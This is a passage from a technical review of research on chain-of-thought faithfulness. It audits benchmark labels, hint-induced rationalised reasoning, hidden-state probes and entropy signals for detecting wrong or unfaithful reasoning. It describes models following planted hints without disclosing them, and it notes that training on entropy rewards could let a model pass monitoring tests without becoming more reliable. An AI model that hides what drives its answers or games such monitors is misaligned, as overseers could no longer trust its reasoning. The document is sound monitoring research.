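| Llama-3.1-8B | 181 | 0.389 | 0.301–0.481 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 186 | 0.251 | 0.166–0.350 |

A second wording, which presented the hint as a note about the answer key, gave 0.390 and 0.270.

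The auditors don't treat this as independent proof. The experiment takes its genuine chains from problems the model had just solved without help and its hint-induced chains from problems it had just failed. The model should therefore be able to recover from a missing step in the genuine chains. This reproduces the proposed mechanism, but the two groups differ in difficulty as well as in how the model reached its answer.

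The labels are noisy too. When the auditors gave Llama the "failed" problems once more without a hint, it solved 59% of them. Only 25% of Llama's problems and 29% of Qwen's were still unsolved after two further attempts. Some of the hint-induced chains may therefore be ordinary solutions the model would have found without the hint. Such noise should normally pull the AUROC toward 0.5, so it probably doesn't explain the inversion.

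The inversion may come partly from how the labels define faithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint can change an answer through the chain of thought even when the chain never mentions it. Such a chain should get a high step-removal score because the answer depends on its text, but it is labeled unfaithful because it omits the hint.

A stronger test would compare genuine and rationalised chains for the same problems, so that problem difficulty could not distinguish them. Even so, the existing results rule out using the step-removal score as a substitute for faithfulness labels. The auditors found one signal that correlated at 0.87 with the score but predicted the human labels no better than chance. A researcher who validated that signal against the score alone would have thought it worked very well.

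### Were the labels the wrong way round?

A complete label swap seems unlikely to explain why the step-removal score's AUROC is far below 0.5, although the benchmark's paper does use its label codes inconsistently. Exchanging the faithful and unfaithful labels would raise that AUROC to 0.651 but lower the judge's from 0.782 to 0.218.

The auditors did find a different error. The release gives each chain a code from 1 to 4 that combines faithfulness with correctness, and its documentation has the correctness half backwards:

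| Code | Meaning in the data | Chains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong answer, faithful | 281 |
| 2 | Wrong answer, unfaithful | 233 |
| 3 | Right answer, faithful | 682 |
| 4 | Right answer, unfaithful | 107 |

The stored answers make this fairly clear. Of the 682 chains with code 3, 679 have a right answer, while only one of the 281 chains with code 1 and a readable answer does. The software could not read an answer in another 80 chains with code 1. The accuracy figures in the benchmark's paper also match the data only if the codes are read this way. Anyone who followed the documentation would have concluded that the score was inverted on wrong answers and uninformative on right ones. The overall AUROC would not have changed, because the documentation and the data agree about which codes mean faithful.

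A separate yes-or-no label for faithfulness agrees with the codes on 95.7% of chains, and using it instead left the split results nearly unchanged.

### How much unfaithfulness comes with wrong answers

In the release, 233 of the 340 unfaithful chains (69%) have wrong answers, compared with 204 of 389 (52%) in the counts that Shen and colleagues published. The release has 120 more chains in total, yet the number of unfaithful chains with right answers fell from 185 to 107, so added chains alone don't explain the difference. The older labels are no longer public, so nobody can check whether the inversion holds under them.

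Wrong answers are modestly associated with unfaithfulness in both versions. Shen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.29 between the two yes-or-no variables and call it weak. The correlation calculated from the release's counts is 0.35.

Some of this association may come from the annotators. The auditors think it plausible that annotators could see whether an answer was correct when they judged the reasoning, and a reader who knows an answer is wrong will probably look harder for faults. The yes-or-no label doesn't remove this worry, because it comes from the same annotation project. The hint experiment helps more because it has no annotators, but it contains only right answers, so we can't use it to measure how often unfaithful reasoning leads to wrong ones.

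Results differ under other definitions of faithfulness. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, map which steps logically support later ones, then measure how much the model's predictions depend on earlier steps outside that support. On mathematical and multi-hop questions, their measure of unfaithfulness was only weakly or inconsistently related to correctness. It's therefore risky to treat the 69% as a fact about language models in general rather than about one set of labels.

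### Reading the two kinds of chain from hidden states

The auditors also trained probes on the models' hidden states to see whether these states contain information that the output probabilities miss. They fed each finished chain back into its model and recorded the hidden state at the end. The probes therefore show what the model represents about a completed text, which may differ from what it represented while writing it.

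| Chains | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 0.709 (significant) | 0.616 (not significant) |
| Right answers | 0.759 (not significant) | 0.701 (significant) |

These AUROCs come from each model's best layer, so they are slightly inflated. With a stricter way of choosing the layer, Llama's result on wrong answers was 0.67. Llama's 0.759 on right answers is higher than either significant result, but it comes from only 26 unfaithful chains, so the apparent contrast between the models may be partly due to sample size.

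Probes trained on wrong answers didn't work on right ones, and vice versa. The auditors hypothesise that an unfaithful mistake and a rationalised correct answer may be different things inside the model.

For Llama's wrong answers, the probe seems to add information beyond the judge's score. The two scores were almost uncorrelated, and averaging them gave an AUROC of 0.699, compared with 0.599 for the judge alone. This improvement was measured on 144 chains from one model.

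Labelled chains are scarce, so the auditors tried to make more. They gave seven models the correct answer to a problem and told them to write a convincing derivation, then trained probes to distinguish these derivations from genuine solutions. The probes beat chance for every model. But when the auditors applied the Llama and Qwen probes to the human-labelled chains, they found no reliable transfer.

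Probes trained on the hint-induced chains did somewhat better. Llama's probes had an average AUROC of 0.616 across layers on the human-labelled wrong answers, even though every chain in their training data ended in a right answer. A probe trained on the questions alone didn't transfer, so difficulty probably isn't the whole explanation. Qwen's probes didn't transfer when the hints came from mathematics problems, but transferred weakly (0.553) when they came from LogiQA. Llama's probes didn't transfer when trained with the LogiQA hints. A developer would therefore need human-labelled chains from each model to find out which artificial examples were worth training on.

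## 2026: entropy along the reasoning and what it predicts

Papers on uncertainty in reasoning use "entropy" to mean token entropy in the reasoning text, entropy at the answer token, or entropy over several sampled answers. One of these can be high while another is low.

Suppose two models each solve the triangle problem in a chain of 100 tokens. Model A assigns probability 1 to every token except one, where it is equally likely to write 13 or 15 for the hypotenuse. It always answers 30 after 13 and 32 after 15. Model B always gets 13 and then 30, but at ten points in the chain it is equally likely to write "so" or "thus".

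| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy | 0.007 | 0.069 |
| Entropy at the answer token | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy over many sampled answers | 0.69 | 0 |

Average token entropy makes Model B look ten times less certain than Model A, although Model A is the one that gets the problem wrong half the time. Entropy at the answer token does not distinguish the two models.

Most research in this area tests whether entropy predicts wrong answers rather than unfaithful reasoning, and the AUROCs below measure how well a signal separates wrong answers from right ones. These results only partly apply to faithfulness. When Model A writes 15 and then 32, its answer is wrong, but its chain may be faithful. In the audited release of FaithCoT-Bench, even knowing which answers were wrong detected unfaithful chains with an AUROC of only 0.70.

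### A rule that entropy must not rise

In March 2026, Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, combined early answering with sampled answers. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 300 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K:

1. The model writes one chain of thought, which a program splits into steps.
2. After each step, the model finishes the solution five times, using at most 150 tokens each time.
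3. The entropy of the five answers after step k is Hₖ.
4. The chain is monotone if Hₖ₊₁ ≤ Hₖ + 0.01 for every k.

On the question about the Huhulians and their TVs, the five answers might split 2–2–1 after the first step (an entropy of 1.05), split 4–1 after the second (0.50), and all agree after the third (0). This chain is monotone because the entropy falls at every step. If the answers had split 2–1–1–1 after the second step, the entropy would have risen to 1.33 and the chain would not have been monotone.

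Of the 300 chains, 221 were monotone, and 68.8% of those had right answers, compared with 46.8% of the rest. Keeping only the monotone chains would raise accuracy by 5.8 points from the overall 63.0%, but would give answers to only 73.7% of the questions. The total fall in entropy from the first step to the last had almost no relation to correctness. Their Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was −0.06. Zhao concluded that it matters whether entropy keeps falling, not how far it falls.

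The rule is a weak filter. It kept 69 wrong answers and discarded 37 right ones. (Zhao's text gives the number of right answers discarded as 42, which is the number of wrong answers discarded.) A majority vote over three complete chains was slightly more accurate at the same coverage, at 70.6%. The three chains used about 830 tokens per question, while Zhao gives a figure of about 1,500 for the entropy method.

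The size of the effect is also uncertain. The accuracy gap between monotone and other chains was 21.9 points in the main experiment but between 5.2 and 13.8 points in three repeats with different random seeds. On the whole GSM8K test set, monotone chains were 93.2% accurate and the others 81.7%, which implies an overall accuracy of 89.5%. The main experiment used a random sample of the same problems, yet its overall accuracy was only 63.0%, so some other part of the setup probably changed between the two runs. On the full set, keeping only monotone chains would raise accuracy by 3.7 points but leave answers for only 68.1% of the problems.

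Zhao found that raising the tolerance from 0 to as much as 0.10 changed nothing, but this is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. Five answers can split in only seven ways, and the entropies of those splits all differ by more than 0.10, so raising the tolerance within that range could matter only when some of the five continuations have no readable answer.

The rule also passes any chain whose entropy never changes. If all five answers agree after the first step and keep agreeing, the entropy stays at zero and the chain counts as monotone. In answer tracing, the same chain would produce a flat curve, which is treated as a sign of post-hoc reasoning. The two readings are compatible, since a model can settle on the right answer early, but they show that a good predictor of correctness may be only weak evidence about faithfulness.

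### The reproduction

In September 2026, Cochran reported an independent reproduction in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*. Cochran registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before the main runs, then tested four models on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems and on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder competition problems. One of the models was a distilled reasoning model, a kind Zhao hadn't tested.

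| Model | Questions | Monotone chains | Accuracy gap (points) | Correlation of total fall with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 56.3% | +9.6 | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 14.6% | +27.5 | +0.41 |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 69.3% | +20.7 | +0.03 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH-500 | 30.2% | +7.5 | +0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 51.1% | +21.9 | +0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 15.7% | +21.9 | +0.37 |
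| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 1.3% | +48.9 | +0.46 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 0.6% | +10.0 | +0.38 |

Monotone chains were more accurate for all three ordinary models on both sets, and all six gaps were statistically significant. Qwen's gaps were close to Zhao's results on the same full test sets (11.5 and 33.3 points). Chains with more entropy rises also tended to be less accurate in all eight rows, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.34. The size of the largest rise added little.

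The claim that the total fall in entropy doesn't matter held up less well. Cochran had set a limit of 0.10 on the size of the correlation, and only two rows met it. One of them, Qwen on GSM8K, is the only combination for which Zhao had reported this correlation, so the new results are consistent with the original finding but show that it doesn't extend to harder problems or to most other models.

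The monotone rule was useless for the distilled model, because only 17 of its 1,319 GSM8K chains (1.3%) and 3 of its 500 MATH-500 chains passed. Longer chains have more chances to fail, but length probably explains only part of this result. Qwen's GSM8K chains typically had four transitions between steps, and 56.3% passed. The distilled model's typically had seven, and if each transition carried the same independent risk of failure as Qwen's, about 37% of chains that long would still pass.

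Cochran also compared the monotone rule with a simpler signal, the entropy of the five answers at the last measured step. This final entropy had a higher AUROC than the monotone rule in all eight rows, and a higher AUROC than the count of rises in seven. A yes-or-no rule is at a disadvantage on AUROC because it produces so many ties, but the count of rises produces far fewer. So the final entropy seems to be the most informative part of the trajectory. That would also explain why the total fall, which is the first entropy minus the last, predicted correctness on MATH-500.

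### Steps, token limits and right answers

Three choices in the setup changed what Cochran was measuring.

The prompt told models to put each reasoning step on its own line, but the program split chains at blank lines. Mistral often followed the instruction literally, so the program read many of its chains as a single block. Cochran excluded 14.0% of Mistral's GSM8K chains, compared with 1.7% of Qwen's, because they had fewer than two usable steps. In a sample of Mistral's chains, the program found a median of 2 steps, where splitting at every new line would have given 8. Chains with fewer steps pass the rule more easily, which may partly explain why Mistral has the highest share of monotone chains in the table.

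The second choice was a limit of 600 tokens on the original chain, which cut off 36% of Qwen's MATH-500 chains. Unfinished chains alone could have produced the correlation of 0.41, because an unfinished solution tends to have both a high final entropy and a wrong answer. Cochran tested this by raising the limit to 1,280 tokens, which cut off only 3.2% of chains. The correlation rose slightly, so this explanation seems to be wrong.

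The distilled model got only 34% of GSM8K problems right, far below its usual level. Cochran attributes this to the 600-token limit. However, only about 13% of the model's GSM8K chains exceeded that limit in a preliminary sample, so something else must have contributed, perhaps the 150-token limit on the continuations.

The third choice was how to decide whether an answer is right. Cochran scored the majority answer among the last five continuations, and the final entropy comes from those same five. This overlap favors final entropy, because a majority answer with strong agreement is more likely to be right. For 100 MATH-500 problems, Cochran had kept Qwen's original chains and scored each chain's own answer instead. The AUROC of final entropy fell from 0.772 to 0.698, while the count of rises stayed at 0.660 and the monotone rule at 0.541. Final entropy still had the highest AUROC, but its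 lead over the count of rises shrank by about two-thirds.

### Signals that change with the model and the task

Entropy at the answer token is even less dependable. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) had six models answer 1,171 problems from five benchmarks, eight times each. Two of them, Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, can answer with or without reasoning. Their weights stay the same in both modes, so any difference must come from the reasoning.

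Althoubi fitted a weighted sum of six signals to MATH-500 to predict whether an answer is right. One signal is the log-probability of the answer tokens. In the 8B model, its weight was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with reasoning on. In the 32B model, the weight was negative in both modes (−0.080 and −0.379).

Althoubi takes the negative weight to mean that when the 8B model reasons, higher confidence at the answer token predicts a wrong answer. But the weight alone doesn't show that, because it depends on the other five signals in the combined score. If answer-token probability and agreement between samples usually rise together, the fit may give agreement a large positive weight and probability a small negative one, even when a high probability on its own would predict a right answer.

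The AUROCs of the separate signals are better evidence of instability. Within a single model, the AUROC of entropy at the answer token ranged from 0.389 on one benchmark, which is worse than chance, to 0.803 on another, which is fairly good. Entropy over the eight sampled answers was much steadier, with average AUROCs between 0.828 and 0.879 across the models.

Sampled answers have a blind spot, though, which is a mistake that the model makes every time. Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem match. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the answer a, the chance that two of them match is

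C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

If four of six wrong samples answer 32 and the other two answer 25, C is 14/30, or 0.47. For the 8B model on MATH-500, C averaged 0.38 without reasoning and 0.51 with it. Average C was higher with reasoning for both models on all five benchmarks. Reasoning also made mistakes less common, so sampled answers remained a good signal overall.

The same limitation matters for faithfulness. If a model follows a hint in every sample without mentioning it, the entropy over its sampled answers will be zero.

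Singal (2026), in *When Thinking Hurts*, found similar instability in vision-language models. The models answered 1,000 questions about whether an object was present in a picture, and Singal measured how well entropy separates a mistaken "yes" from a correct one.

| Model | Entropy of the answer | Average token entropy in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct (no reasoning) | 0.899 | |
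| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 0.492 | 0.647 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 0.716 | 0.759 |

The entropy of the answer was no better than guessing for the Qwen reasoning model, but it still carried some information for GLM. Each reasoning model gave only about 35 mistaken yes answers, so by the usual approximation these AUROCs have margins of error of about ±0.10. The difference between the two models is probably real, but the AUROCs of GLM's two signals are too close to tell which signal is better.

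The comparison between the two Qwen models is less controlled than Althoubi's, because the models were trained separately and have different weights. The reasoning version also gave no clear answer to 22% of the questions, while the other version answered all of them. If the unanswered questions were the difficult ones, where entropy would have been high and mistakes common, excluding them could explain part of the fall from 0.899. On a harder set of visual questions, the entropy of the reasoning model's answers had an AUROC of 0.662, so the signal doesn't disappear on every task.

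### Commitment before the answer token

Both researchers suggest that the reasoning settles the answer before the model reaches the answer token. In the triangle example, Model A's only real uncertainty is whether to write 13 or 15. Once it has written 15, the last line gives 32 and the model only has to copy it. The probability at the answer token is then close to 1, whether the answer is right or wrong.

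This differs from the early commitment that Cox and colleagues looked for, where the model has an answer before it writes any reasoning. Model A doesn't have an answer until halfway through its reasoning, which may be entirely faithful.

Commitment of this kind would explain why entropy at the answer token can predict no better than chance. The model would have been uncertain earlier in the text, where token entropy can still detect it. Entropy over complete sampled chains would detect it too, because each new chain passes through the uncertain point again. If models differ in how firmly their reasoning settles the answer, the answer-token signal could work in some models but not others. Singal suggests that GLM's training encourages it to answer while still unsure, since it failed to give a clear answer only 1.3% of the time.

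The explanation may also fit Cochran's result for final entropy, which is calculated from several continuations of one chain. In 65 of the 67 finished chains that Cochran examined, the last measured point came just before the part that states the answer, so the model still had something to work out. If the chain had already stated its answer, all the continuations should repeat it.

It doesn't fully explain a change of sign, however. Commitment pushes the probability toward 1 for both right and wrong answers, which makes it less useful for telling them apart. For confidence to predict mistakes, the model would have to commit more firmly in wrong chains than in right ones, and neither researcher shows that it does. Singal's results also come only from runs in which the model always takes its most probable token, and random sampling might restore some of the lost signal.

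### Rewarding falls in token entropy

A more favourable claim comes from Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*. They report that token entropy falls more often and further in reasoning that leads to right answers than in reasoning that leads to wrong ones. They turned this into a training reward. If Hₜ is the token entropy at position t and the reasoning is T tokens long, the score is

ERR = Σₜ max(Hₜ₋₁ − Hₜ − ε, 0) / log(T + 1)

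The sum includes only falls larger than a small constant ε (0.01 by default), and the divisor limits the advantage of writing more. A second phase of training then rewards shorter responses. For the smallest of their four models, they report 8.7% higher accuracy and 20% shorter responses.

Both this finding and Zhao's treat falling entropy as a good sign, but the two measures treat rises in opposite ways. If we ignore ε, the total of all the falls equals the total of all the rises plus the first value minus the last. If token entropy goes 1.2, 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, the falls add up to 1.0. If it goes 1.2, 0.2, 1.2, 0.2, 1.2, 0.2 instead, the falls add up to 3.0, and the score is more than twice as high even after dividing by the slightly larger logarithm. Zhao's rule would reject the second pattern. The findings don't contradict each other, because one measure uses token entropy and the other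 uses sampled answers, but evidence for one measure isn't evidence for the other.

The evidence that falling entropy indicates good reasoning is also thin. The main comparison pools many attempts at the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition and plots the average entropy of right and wrong attempts. Most of the right attempts probably come from the easier problems, so the curves may partly reflect the difference between easy and hard problems. Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem would remove this difference, but the researchers show only one example of such a comparison.

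Jiang and colleagues don't test faithfulness or present the score as a detector. They say that a fall in entropy doesn't validate a step, and they give the reward only when the final answer is right, because otherwise a model could earn it with convincing nonsense. Training on such a score could make entropy less useful for monitoring. Cochran warns that a model trained to produce smoothly falling answer entropy would pass the monotone test without becoming more reliable.

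### A direct test against a measure of faithfulness

Liu and colleagues tested whether entropy is related to unfaithfulness itself, which they measured by how much a model's predictions depend on earlier steps that the current step or answer doesn't logically need. Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, identified which earlier steps were needed.

For the final answer, they compute two Kullback–Leibler divergences and add them up over the answer's tokens. Let q be the question:

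D₁ = KL(p(· | q, all steps) ‖ p(· | q, supporting steps))

D₂ = KL(p(· | q, supporting steps) ‖ p(· | q))

unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

D₁ measures how much the other steps change the prediction, and D₂ measures how much the supporting steps do. The same formulas give a score for each earlier step. For the whole chain, the researchers add up D₁ and D₂ over all the steps and the answer before dividing.

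Suppose the supporting step for the triangle answer is "5 + 12 + 13 = 30", and the only possible answers are 30 and 32. The probability of 30 is 0.50 given the question alone, 0.90 with the supporting step, and 0.95 with all the steps. Then D₁ is 0.017, D₂ is 0.368 and the unfaithfulness is 0.04. Nearly all of the chain's effect on the answer comes from the supporting step, as it should.

This definition leaves out the most discussed kind of unfaithful reasoning. If a model takes its answer straight from the question, the written steps hardly change the prediction, so D₁ and D₂ are both close to zero. The score is then a ratio of two tiny numbers and could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

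As a check, the researchers told Qwen3-30B that an expert had endorsed its earlier answer, and instructed it not to mention this. The average unfaithfulness of the answer rose, as intended, from 0.031 to 0.050 on one set of mathematics problems, from 0.029 to 0.062 on another, and from 0.055 to 0.077 on multi-hop questions. This may be simply because the supporting steps have less to contribute when the prompt already contains the answer, so D₂ falls and the ratio rises.

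The researchers then compared unfaithfulness with entropy at the answer tokens, for ten combinations of model and question set:

| Measure | Spearman correlation with answer entropy |
|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness of the whole chain | 0.04 to 0.24 |
| Unfaithfulness of the answer step | 0.33 to 0.80 |
| D₁ of the answer step | 0.48 to 0.88 |
| D₂ of the answer step | −0.03 to 0.42 |

The paper reports no clear link between entropy over the whole chain and how much the answer depends on steps that shouldn't matter. All ten correlations are positive but too small to help judge a single chain. Entropy at the answer step has a clear positive link in every combination, so when the model is less certain of its answer, that answer tends to depend more on those steps.

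The correlation between token entropy and unfaithfulness can weaken or reverse at steps further from the answer. Liu and colleagues compared each step's unfaithfulness with its token entropy, and grouped the steps by how many logical links separate them from the answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on multi-hop questions, the correlation was 0.35 at the answer, 0.07 one link away, −0.45 two links away and about −0.5 beyond that. When Qwen3-30B used its own layout instead of numbered steps, the correlation on mathematics problems weakened but remained positive at every distance. Because the correlation can reverse, a detector that treats high token entropy as a warning may work at the answer but mislead at steps further from it.

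### Is part of the link automatic?

Answer entropy and D₁ both come from the distribution p(· | q, all steps), so some of the correlation between them may result from how they are defined. The ceiling that flattens answer-probability curves also keeps D₁ small when the model is almost certain of its answer.

Suppose removing the unneeded steps always lowers the logit gap between 30 and 32 by exactly 1. The influence of those steps is then the same in both rows of this table:

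| Probability of 30 with all steps | Probability of 30 with supporting steps only | Answer entropy | D₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.269 | 0.693 | 0.120 |
| 0.993 | 0.982 | 0.040 | 0.005 |

D₁ is about 25 times larger when the model is uncertain. For two options and a small change δ in the logit gap, D₁ is approximately ½p(1 − p)δ². The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5, where entropy is also largest, so D₁ would tend to rise with entropy even if δ were unrelated to entropy.

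Two of the results suggest that the link isn't entirely automatic. D₂ is also a divergence between the model's own predictions, yet its correlation with answer entropy is mostly weak. This is only partial evidence, because D₂ doesn't use the distribution whose entropy is being measured. The earlier steps provide stronger evidence, because D₁ and entropy do come from the same distribution there, yet their correlation often disappears or turns negative. Sharing a distribution therefore doesn't guarantee a positive correlation. It may have less effect in those steps because much of their entropy comes from choices of wording.

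So the correlation at the answer step is probably partly real and partly a result of how Liu and colleagues measured it, and their figures can't separate the two. Measuring changes in the logits instead of the probabilities would remove most of the part caused by the measurement. Comparing answer entropy between chains written with and without a planted hint would also help, because whether a chain had a hint doesn't depend on the model's probabilities.
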